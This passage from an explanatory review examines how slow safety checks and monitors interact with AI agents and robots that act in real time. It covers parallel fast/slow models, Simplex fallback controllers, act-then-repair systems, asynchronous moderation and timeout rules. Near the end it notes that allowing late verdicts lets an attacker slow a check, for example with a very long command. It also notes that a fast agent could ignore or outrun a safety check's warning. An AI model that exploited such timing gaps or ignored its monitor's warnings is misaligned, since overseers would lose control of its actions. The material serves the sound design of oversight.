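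| Reinforcement learning on both sets of runs | 87.5% | 2.0 | 2.94 m |

The best trained version had about one-ninth as many collisions as the untrained model, with the same delay per decision. Part of the improvement came from making fewer decisions. The untrained model moves 0.62 metres per decision, so it needs about 161 decisions and eight minutes of waiting to travel 100 metres. The trained model needs 34 decisions and less than two minutes of waiting. Its collisions while thinking fell by nearly the same proportion as its decisions, from about 7.0 to 1.5 per 100 metres.

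Collisions while acting fell much more, from about 10.8 to 0.6 per 100 metres. Making fewer decisions can't explain the whole drop, so the trained model must also have chosen better actions. For an agent with a fixed delay, a better action is one that will still be safe three seconds after the picture was taken.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because the untrained model reached its destination only a quarter of the time. The routes were also in the least crowded setting, and the delay was always three seconds. A model on a shared server might answer in two seconds at one moment and ten at the next, which would be harder to allow for. Xu and colleagues did not train a version without the delay, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning to drive and how much from learning to handle the delay.

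*Engagement Process* (2026) does make that comparison, in a simpler experiment. Before each task, an agent chose one of five levels of deliberation, where higher levels were more accurate but slower. One version trained in a setting where deliberation took no time, and it learned to choose the slowest level. When tested in a setting where deliberation did take time, it missed the deadline in 79.0% of tasks. A version trained in that second setting never missed one. An agent trained while the world is paused can therefore learn to overthink, because its training never penalises the delay.

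Pan and colleagues moved the slow thinking to the time between games, when GPT-6.1-sol acted as Jev's teacher. It studied Jev's failures, tried other moves from saved positions with the game paused, and then wrote short instructions, such as telling the snake to keep an escape route instead of chasing food into a dead end. Jev practised with a draft of the instructions at its normal speed, and the researchers kept a new version only if it raised Jev's score on separate tasks.

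After two rounds, Jev's average score at normal speed had risen from 13.5 to 24.2. Jev improved in all six games and never called the teacher during play. The improvement depended on practice. In a one-round comparison, instructions based only on records of Jev's failures left the average at 13.1, while instructions that both models had tried out raised it to 19.4.

Pan and colleagues also gave the final instructions to three other models, and all three improved on average. But one of them, StartLux 27B, got worse at two games, and its Tetris score fell from 33.1 to 24.1. So a designer who reuses stored advice in a different agent has to test it again at that agent's speed. The method also requires saving a situation and replaying it with different actions, which is easy in a game but often impossible with a physical robot.

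## How can an agent act safely while the check is still running?

The delivery robots that Xu and colleagues tested in RT-SAFE stood still while their models were processing, and most of their collisions happened then. An agent with a slow check can wait like this for the verdict, or it can let a faster process act in the meantime, hand control to a simple controller that engineers trust, or act first and repair any damage afterwards. The best choice depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action and on what happens during the delay.

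### Waiting for the verdict

Waiting for a check works best when the delay does no harm. OpenAI advises developers to use a blocking check, which finishes before the agent starts, if starting the agent would be too costly or risky. It advises running the check alongside the agent if a quick response matters more than avoiding wasted work. Its software can also pause an agent before a sensitive action, such as cancelling a customer's order, until a person approves.

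As a rough rule, waiting is worthwhile if

p × H > c × t

where p is the chance that the check stops a harmful action, H is the harm that would remain after any repair, c is the cost of each second of delay, and t is the check latency. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the check will stop a deletion that would cost someone ten hours of work. The check then saves 36 seconds on average, so a wait of 3.6 seconds is worthwhile. If a backup could restore the folder in a minute, the check would save only 0.06 seconds on average, and the agent could reasonably delete the folder at once and check afterwards.

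Designers can reduce the need to wait by making actions easier to undo. An agent can move a file to a recycle bin instead of erasing it. An email program can hold each message for ten seconds before sending it, which gives a slow check time to finish while the agent does other work.

These methods don't help a robot in traffic. A car at 50 km/h travels 50 metres in 3.6 seconds, and it keeps driving unchecked while it waits. Standing still can also be harmful, as the RT-SAFE robots showed.

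Faster hardware would more often make it practical to wait for the check. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) estimate that a chip they have designed but not yet built could return a small safety model's verdict in a millisecond or less.

### Acting while a slower model thinks

When the environment keeps changing while an agent thinks, a fast process can choose each action while a slow one works on the harder questions. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents AgileThinker, a game-playing agent that runs two language models side by side. The planning model reasons at length about a snapshot of the game. The reactive model starts near the end of each step, looks at the latest state and chooses a move before the step ends.

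AgileThinker's reactive model can also read the planning model's unfinished reasoning. In one Snake game, a fast model on its own steered toward the nearest food and trapped the snake three moves later. A slow model on its own detected the trap, but it was still analyzing an old position when the snake had to move. AgileThinker's reactive model picked up the warning from the planning model in time and steered toward safer food.

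Wen and colleagues tested AgileThinker in three games. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits them. In Snake, the player eats apples that soon disappear while avoiding obstacles and the snake's own body. In Overcooked, the player makes soup with a scripted partner. Each game advances after the models generate a set number of tokens, so the results don't depend on hardware speed. If the agent has no move ready, it keeps moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake and stands still in Overcooked.

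The table shows average scores at medium difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Game | Agent | 32,000 tokens per step | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Fast model alone | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| | Slow model alone | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| | AgileThinker | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Snake | Fast model alone | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| | Slow model alone | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
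| | AgileThinker | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Overcooked | Fast model alone | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| | Slow model alone | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | AgileThinker | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The slow model's score drops sharply as the steps get shorter, while AgileThinker's falls much more gradually. AgileThinker isn't always best, since the slow model alone did better in Freeway and Snake when it had plenty of time, and the fast model alone did slightly better in Snake at the shortest steps. Harder games favour AgileThinker. With 8,000 tokens per step, the fast model's average score fell from 0.89 in easy games to 0.15 in hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

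The reactive model also needs the right token allowance for each step. With only 500 tokens, it couldn't make good use of the planner's advice. If it started too early, it also finished early and missed reasoning that the planner produced later in the step. The best allowance was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games, so designers have to tune it for each task.

These steps are long for a robot. The models took about 0.047 seconds per token, so 4,000 tokens take more than three minutes. When Wen and colleagues repeated the test with a real clock, they used six-minute steps. AgileThinker again did best in all three games, but the test doesn't show that the same two models could steer a vehicle through traffic.

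AgileThinker also needs access to the planner's raw reasoning, which several large AI companies don't provide. The researchers tried a reduced version with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which the reactive model received only the planner's finished answer. In Freeway with 4,000 tokens per step, this version scored 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the fast model and 0.05 for the slow one.

These scores measure how well the agents played. A collision in Freeway only delays the player, so an agent can have several and still score well. The reactive model's instructions also call the planner's advice a "strategic reference, not a mandatory instruction". If the slow process were a safety check, the fast one could ignore its warnings or act before they arrived.

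### Checking an action already under way

*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives the slow process a role closer to a safety check. A simulated robot rescues valuable objects from fires, floods and strong winds. A fast controller picks an object and the robot sets off towards it. While the robot keeps moving, a language model called the reflector uses the latest observations to assess whether the action still makes sense. If it doesn't, the reflector selects a better target.

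To count the time that models spend thinking, Zheng and colleagues convert it into frames of the simulation:

frames = seconds of thinking × frames per second, rounded up

The simulation runs at 30 frames per second, so a decision that takes 2.54 seconds lets the fire spread for 77 frames before the robot moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 13.05 seconds per decision, or 392 frames, which is about a quarter of the 1,500 frames a fire can last. The model rescued 77% of the objects' value from fires when the simulation paused while it was thinking, but 10% when the fire kept burning.

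Rounding up to whole frames makes little difference for slow models but overstates how long very fast checks take. A 10 ms rule check takes 0.3 of a frame but counts as a whole frame, or 33 ms.

The results for different combinations show how much each part contributes. The value rescued is an average across fires, floods and wind, and a damaged object counts for half its value.

| Agent | Average delay before acting | Value rescued |
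|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 0 s | 19% |
| Simple rules and reflector | 0 s | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 choosing every action | 2.54 s | 25% |
| Planner that lists several targets in advance | 0.40 s | 40% |
| Planner and reflector | 0.38 s | 44% |

The reflector nearly doubled the value rescued by the simple rules, but it added only four percentage points for the planner, which was already choosing well. The planner keeps its list until the situation has changed too much, as measured by a score that combines the time elapsed, how far the robot has moved, and changes in the objects and the hazard. It therefore doesn't have to call the language model before every action.

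Zheng and colleagues compare their best result, 44%, with the 25% that GPT-3.5 achieved alone. That comparison overstates the design's benefit, because their reflector was a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training on 1,000 expert examples, and GPT-3.5 with that training reached 35% on its own.

The reflector's instructions can cover blocked paths and safety violations as well as better targets, but the researchers measured only the value of the objects rescued. They didn't report how often the robot did something dangerous before the reflector corrected it. A robot that heads for a less valuable object can turn back and lose only a few seconds, but a correction two seconds later doesn't help if the robot's first movement has already knocked someone over.

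### Learning when to stop thinking

A single model can also learn to divide its time between thinking and acting. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on Snake and on Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. The game clock kept running, so if the model had no move ready when a step ended, the game went on without one.

Their method has three parts. The model trains in games that keep running while it reasons. New observations enter its reasoning as they arrive, so it can detect that a car has moved in the meantime. The clock also starts slowly, at 1,600 tokens per step, and the researchers shorten the step by about 20% every 40 rounds of training, reaching 50 tokens after 640 rounds.

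All three parts helped, but at different speeds. On the Snake tasks used in training, adding new observations during reasoning raised the average reward from 0.56 to 0.94 with 200 tokens per step, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 with 50. Gradually speeding up the clock then raised the reward at 50 tokens to 0.85. An agent with time for only a few words of reasoning gains little from an update halfway through, and more from first learning good habits at a slower pace.

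Schneider and colleagues also distinguished between failures where an agent makes a wrong move and failures where it comes to harm because it hasn't moved yet. The table shows the results for a Frogger task that none of the agents had practised, in which the frog has to cross the road and return.

| Agent | Tokens per step | Failed by not acting in time | Failed by a wrong move | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
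| Trained with the game paused | 400 | 50.8% | 0% | 49.2% |
| | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Forced to answer within every step | 400 | 0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| | 50 | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Trained to choose when to answer | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The agent trained with the game paused never made a wrong move, but at the fastest speed it never moved in time. Forcing the agent to answer within every step eliminated late moves but produced many wrong ones. The agent that could choose when to answer made some late moves and some wrong ones. It succeeded far more often than the others at the fastest speed, but forced answers did slightly better at the slower speed.

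In the same study, AgileThinker averaged 18% of the reward on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 83% for the new method. This doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' results, because Schneider and colleagues built their version of AgileThinker on a much smaller model and gave it at most 400 tokens per step, a tenth of the tokens allowed in the shortest step of the original tests.

Failure in Frogger means being hit by a car, so these results come closer to measuring safety than AgileThinker's scores or the value of rescued objects. But the game is simple, and even the best agent failed in 31% of runs at the fastest speed. The training method also requires control over the clock, which is impossible in the physical world. RT-SAFE counted collisions in a realistic street, but its robots had no fast process to act for them. So none of these studies shows how many accidents a fast process would prevent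 while a separate safety check was running.

### Handing control to a simple controller

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over the Arizona desert. The student's F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, called three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

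*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance. A monitor watches a main controller that engineers can't fully verify, such as a person or a neural network. The monitor usually lets the controller's commands through unchanged, but if they would lead to danger, it changes them or switches to a backup. The main controller can be as complicated as its designers like, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how it works.

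The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts:

- a complex controller that normally runs the machine;
- a simple safety controller whose behaviour engineers have verified;
- a decision module that switches from one to the other.

This design suits slow ethical or safety reasoning because the decision module doesn't need to wait for it. A language model can take any amount of time to judge a manoeuvre, provided the safety controller takes over while it can still prevent harm. The decision module's own test must be quick, and in a small enough setting it can be a lookup in a precomputed shield.

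### When to switch

Hobbs and colleagues explain the switching condition with the example of a car driving towards a wall. Once the car is too close to stop, a crash is certain even though it hasn't hit anything yet. The decision module therefore has to check whether the fallback action would still work, and switch to it while it still would.

If the fallback action is braking, the distance needed to stop is v² / (2b), where v is the speed and b is the deceleration. *Stopping* can't begin until the system has noticed the wall, made its decision and applied the brakes, so the car needs at least

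d = v × τ + v² / (2b)

where τ is the total delay. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 12.1 metres to stop and another 1.4 metres for every tenth of a second of delay.

This assumes that the car keeps a steady speed during the delay. A designer who doesn't trust the complex controller has to assume that the car might accelerate. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to allow for this, which is to multiply the fastest rate at which the machine's state can change by the length of a time step, and switch that much earlier. The last column of the table assumes that the car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared until the brakes come on.

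| Delay before braking starts | Distance needed at steady speed | Distance needed if the car accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 12.2 m | 12.2 m |
| 0.1 s | 13.4 m | 14.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 19.0 m | 22.1 m |
| 1.57 s | 33.9 m | 47.1 m |

A delay of 1.57 seconds, the time that the language-model check in *SAFETY SENTRY* added, nearly quadruples the distance if the car might accelerate. The switch itself therefore can't depend on a check that slow. A quick monitor can leave time for one, though. At a steady speed, the time left before the car has to brake is

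time left = (d − v² / (2b)) / v

At 40 metres from an obstacle, the car has about 2.0 seconds before it must brake, so it can wait for the 1.57-second check and brake if the result is bad. At 30 metres it has only 1.3 seconds, so the monitor has to start braking before the result arrives, even if the manoeuvre would have turned out to be safe. The reaction times of the monitor and the brakes would shorten both figures slightly.

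Switching too early is also a problem. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. Pilots don't regard a takeover as a nuisance if it happens with less time than that to spare. With no time to spare, the aircraft would just scrape the ground, so the system has to switch within that 1.5-second window. One pilot told researchers that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

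The decision module also needs a rule for handing control back. If it returns control as soon as the danger passes, the complex controller may steer straight back towards the danger, and the two controllers can alternate rapidly. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is on a path that clears the ground. Winfield's robot had no such rule and could abandon a rescue half a second after starting it.

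### What the guarantee depends on

Simplex can guarantee safety only if the fallback action leaves the machine somewhere it can remain safe. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it circle in clear air. Engineers also have to prove beforehand that the fallback works from every state in which the module might use it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this advance proof with checks while the system runs. This lets designers use a neural network as the backup, but it adds computation when the system has the least time for it. In one of the paper's case studies, the design prevented collisions among groups of simulated F-16s even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

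*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety controller and decision module must also run correctly and on time. The original Simplex design protects the machine only from faults in the complex controller. If both controllers and the decision module share a processor and a slow model overloads it, the module may switch to the safety controller too late.

A safe fallback can still make a system hard to use. An earlier Simplex design for self-driving cars could respond to a missed obstacle only by stopping completely. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before that. When the safety layer rejects an action, it sends the driving software a list of the limits the action broke and requests a new one. If the new action passes, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car falls back on the safe action. For example, the car might be able to steer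 around an obstacle instead of stopping.

Bansal and colleagues prove that this procedure always returns a safe action under three assumptions. First, the safety layer never approves an unsafe action. Second, the car starts in a state from which a safe action exists, and that action always leads to another such state. Third, the safety layer operates within the conditions it was designed for. For example, its obstacle detector is guaranteed to find an object only if the object is tall enough for its distance from the car, which limits how fast the car may go.

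The proof treats the rejected action, the second attempt and the fallback as choices in the same state, but in a real car all three have to fit before the switching point. If the second attempt takes half a second at 50 km/h, the car travels another 6.9 metres, so the safety layer has to either reject the first action half a second earlier or skip the second attempt.

Simplex is much better suited to avoiding collisions than to resolving moral conflicts, because it needs a fallback that engineers can agree is safe. When two proxy humans headed for the hole in Winfield and colleagues' experiment, the robot could often save only one of them, and stopping would have saved neither. Someone would have had to decide whom to save before a simple controller could take over.

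### Acting first and repairing the damage

The last option is to let the action go ahead and look at the result. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that does this for software agents and simulated household robots. Each rule names a tool, describes a harmful result in ordinary language, and explains how to repair it. After the agent uses the tool, its language model checks its surroundings for that harm. One rule covers sensitive files that the agent has copied to an unprotected folder. If the model finds one, it deletes the copy, makes sure no others are exposed, and abandons the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

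The table shows the average times for the three kinds of agent in the tests.

| Agent | Running the task | Detecting the harm | Repairing it | Writing a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming agent | 10.2 s | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | 49.3 s |
| Household robot (simulated) | 20.8 s | 8.6 s | 22.2 s | 94.0 s |
| Agent that uses a web browser | 74.3 s | 11.7 s | 25.9 s | 36.3 s |

A harmful action by the programming agent stays in effect for about 17 seconds, from the start of the check to the end of the repair. That is quick enough to remove an untrusted program that hasn't done anything yet. But if the agent has opened a connection that lets an outsider control the computer, the outsider could take about 170 megabytes in that time by downloading 10 megabytes a second. The household robot needs about 31 seconds, which is a long time if it has left a metal fork in a running microwave.

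Many actions can't be repaired. Xiao and colleagues tested the programming agent on 25 kinds of harm and considered repair possible for only seven. For the other 18, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online, the system can only help prevent a repeat.

Within these limits, the system detected 542 of the 567 harmful results that the programming agent produced and all 143 that the household robot produced. It repaired 134 of the robot's 143. It raised no false alarms in 50 safe household tasks, although with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as about 6%. These results used rules that the researchers had written for the kinds of harm in the tests. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection for the programming agent fell from 96% to about 85%.

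Checking afterwards also slows the agent down, because AIR completes its check before the agent takes the next step. Safe household tasks took 39.6 seconds with AIR and 27.4 without it, an increase of 44%. For the browser agent, the increase was 40%. Xiao and colleagues suggest using simple rules to skip most checks, or running a small, fast model in parallel and adding a short pause between steps. The pause gives the model a chance to stop the agent after a first harmful action and before a second.

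### Checking output that people are already reading

Companies face a similar choice when they check what a chatbot writes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal model, Safety Reasoner, that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. In some recent launches, this kind of reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power.

OpenAI says a model like Safety Reasoner can be too slow and costly to run on everything. It uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content on sensitive subjects such as biology and self-harm, and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. For images and for its video generator Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks the output step by step and blocks unsafe results in real time. Sometimes it runs asynchronously, so the user doesn't have to wait and OpenAI can still intervene if it finds a problem.

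OpenAI doesn't specify these circumstances, how long the verdicts take, or how much unsafe content users see before it intervenes. If, for example, a chatbot writes 50 tokens per second and the verdict arrives three seconds after a dangerous passage begins, the user has already received 150 tokens, or around 110 words. That may be harmless if the passage is the opening of a long set of instructions, but it could be enough to reveal a password. The company can remove the text from the screen, but the user may already have read or copied it.

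Asynchronous checking makes most sense when harm builds up gradually. If an account sends hundreds of suspicious requests, a slow check has many chances to detect a pattern, and the company can close the account before the user has assembled anything dangerous. Asynchronous checking is a poor choice if a single reply or action could do serious harm.

### What happens when no verdict arrives

All these systems need a rule for what to do when a verdict is late, and each rule leads to a different kind of error.

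| System | Without a verdict in time | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | Blocks the action | Stops harmless work |
| Agents in Freeway and Snake | Keep moving in the same direction | Move into danger |
| Robot with a reflector | Continues its current action | Completes a harmful or useless action |
| Simplex | Uses the fallback action | Brakes or turns away unnecessarily |
| AIR and asynchronous checks | The action has already happened | Harm continues until the verdict |

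The effect on the error rates is easy to calculate if late verdicts are equally likely for all actions. Let q be the share of verdicts that arrive late, m the check's usual false-negative rate and f its usual false-positive rate. Then

- if late actions go ahead, the false-negative rate becomes m + q × (1 − m);
- if the system blocks them, the false-positive rate becomes f + q × (1 − f).

Suppose a check has the error rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode, 17% false negatives and 0.4% false positives, and 2% of its verdicts are late. Allowing the actions whose verdicts are late raises the false-negative rate to 18.7%, while blocking them raises the false-positive rate to 2.4%. If 100 out of 100,000 actions are dangerous, allowing late actions lets through about two more dangerous ones, and blocking them stops about 2,000 more harmless ones. Blocking is then the better rule only if one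 dangerous action does more harm than about 1,200 needless interruptions. Deleting a company's database would easily do that much harm, but misfiling a document would not.

Late verdicts are probably not spread so evenly, because difficult cases take longer to judge. In a two-stage check like auto mode's, only flagged actions go on to the slow reasoning stage. If the deadline is one second and the reasoning takes three, every flagged action times out. If the system lets those actions through, the check stops nothing. If it blocks them, it acts like the filter alone, with fewer misses but far more false alarms than the full check. Letting late actions through also gives an attacker a reason to slow the check down, for example with a very long command.

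Blocking a command doesn't stop a machine that is already moving, so the machine needs a fallback action. Its designers also have to consider what happens if the fallback system is faulty. Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system for aircraft, doesn't take over if a system it relies on has failed, so an unconscious pilot would get no help. Its designers accepted that risk because, with faulty navigation data, the system could roll a healthy pilot's aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.
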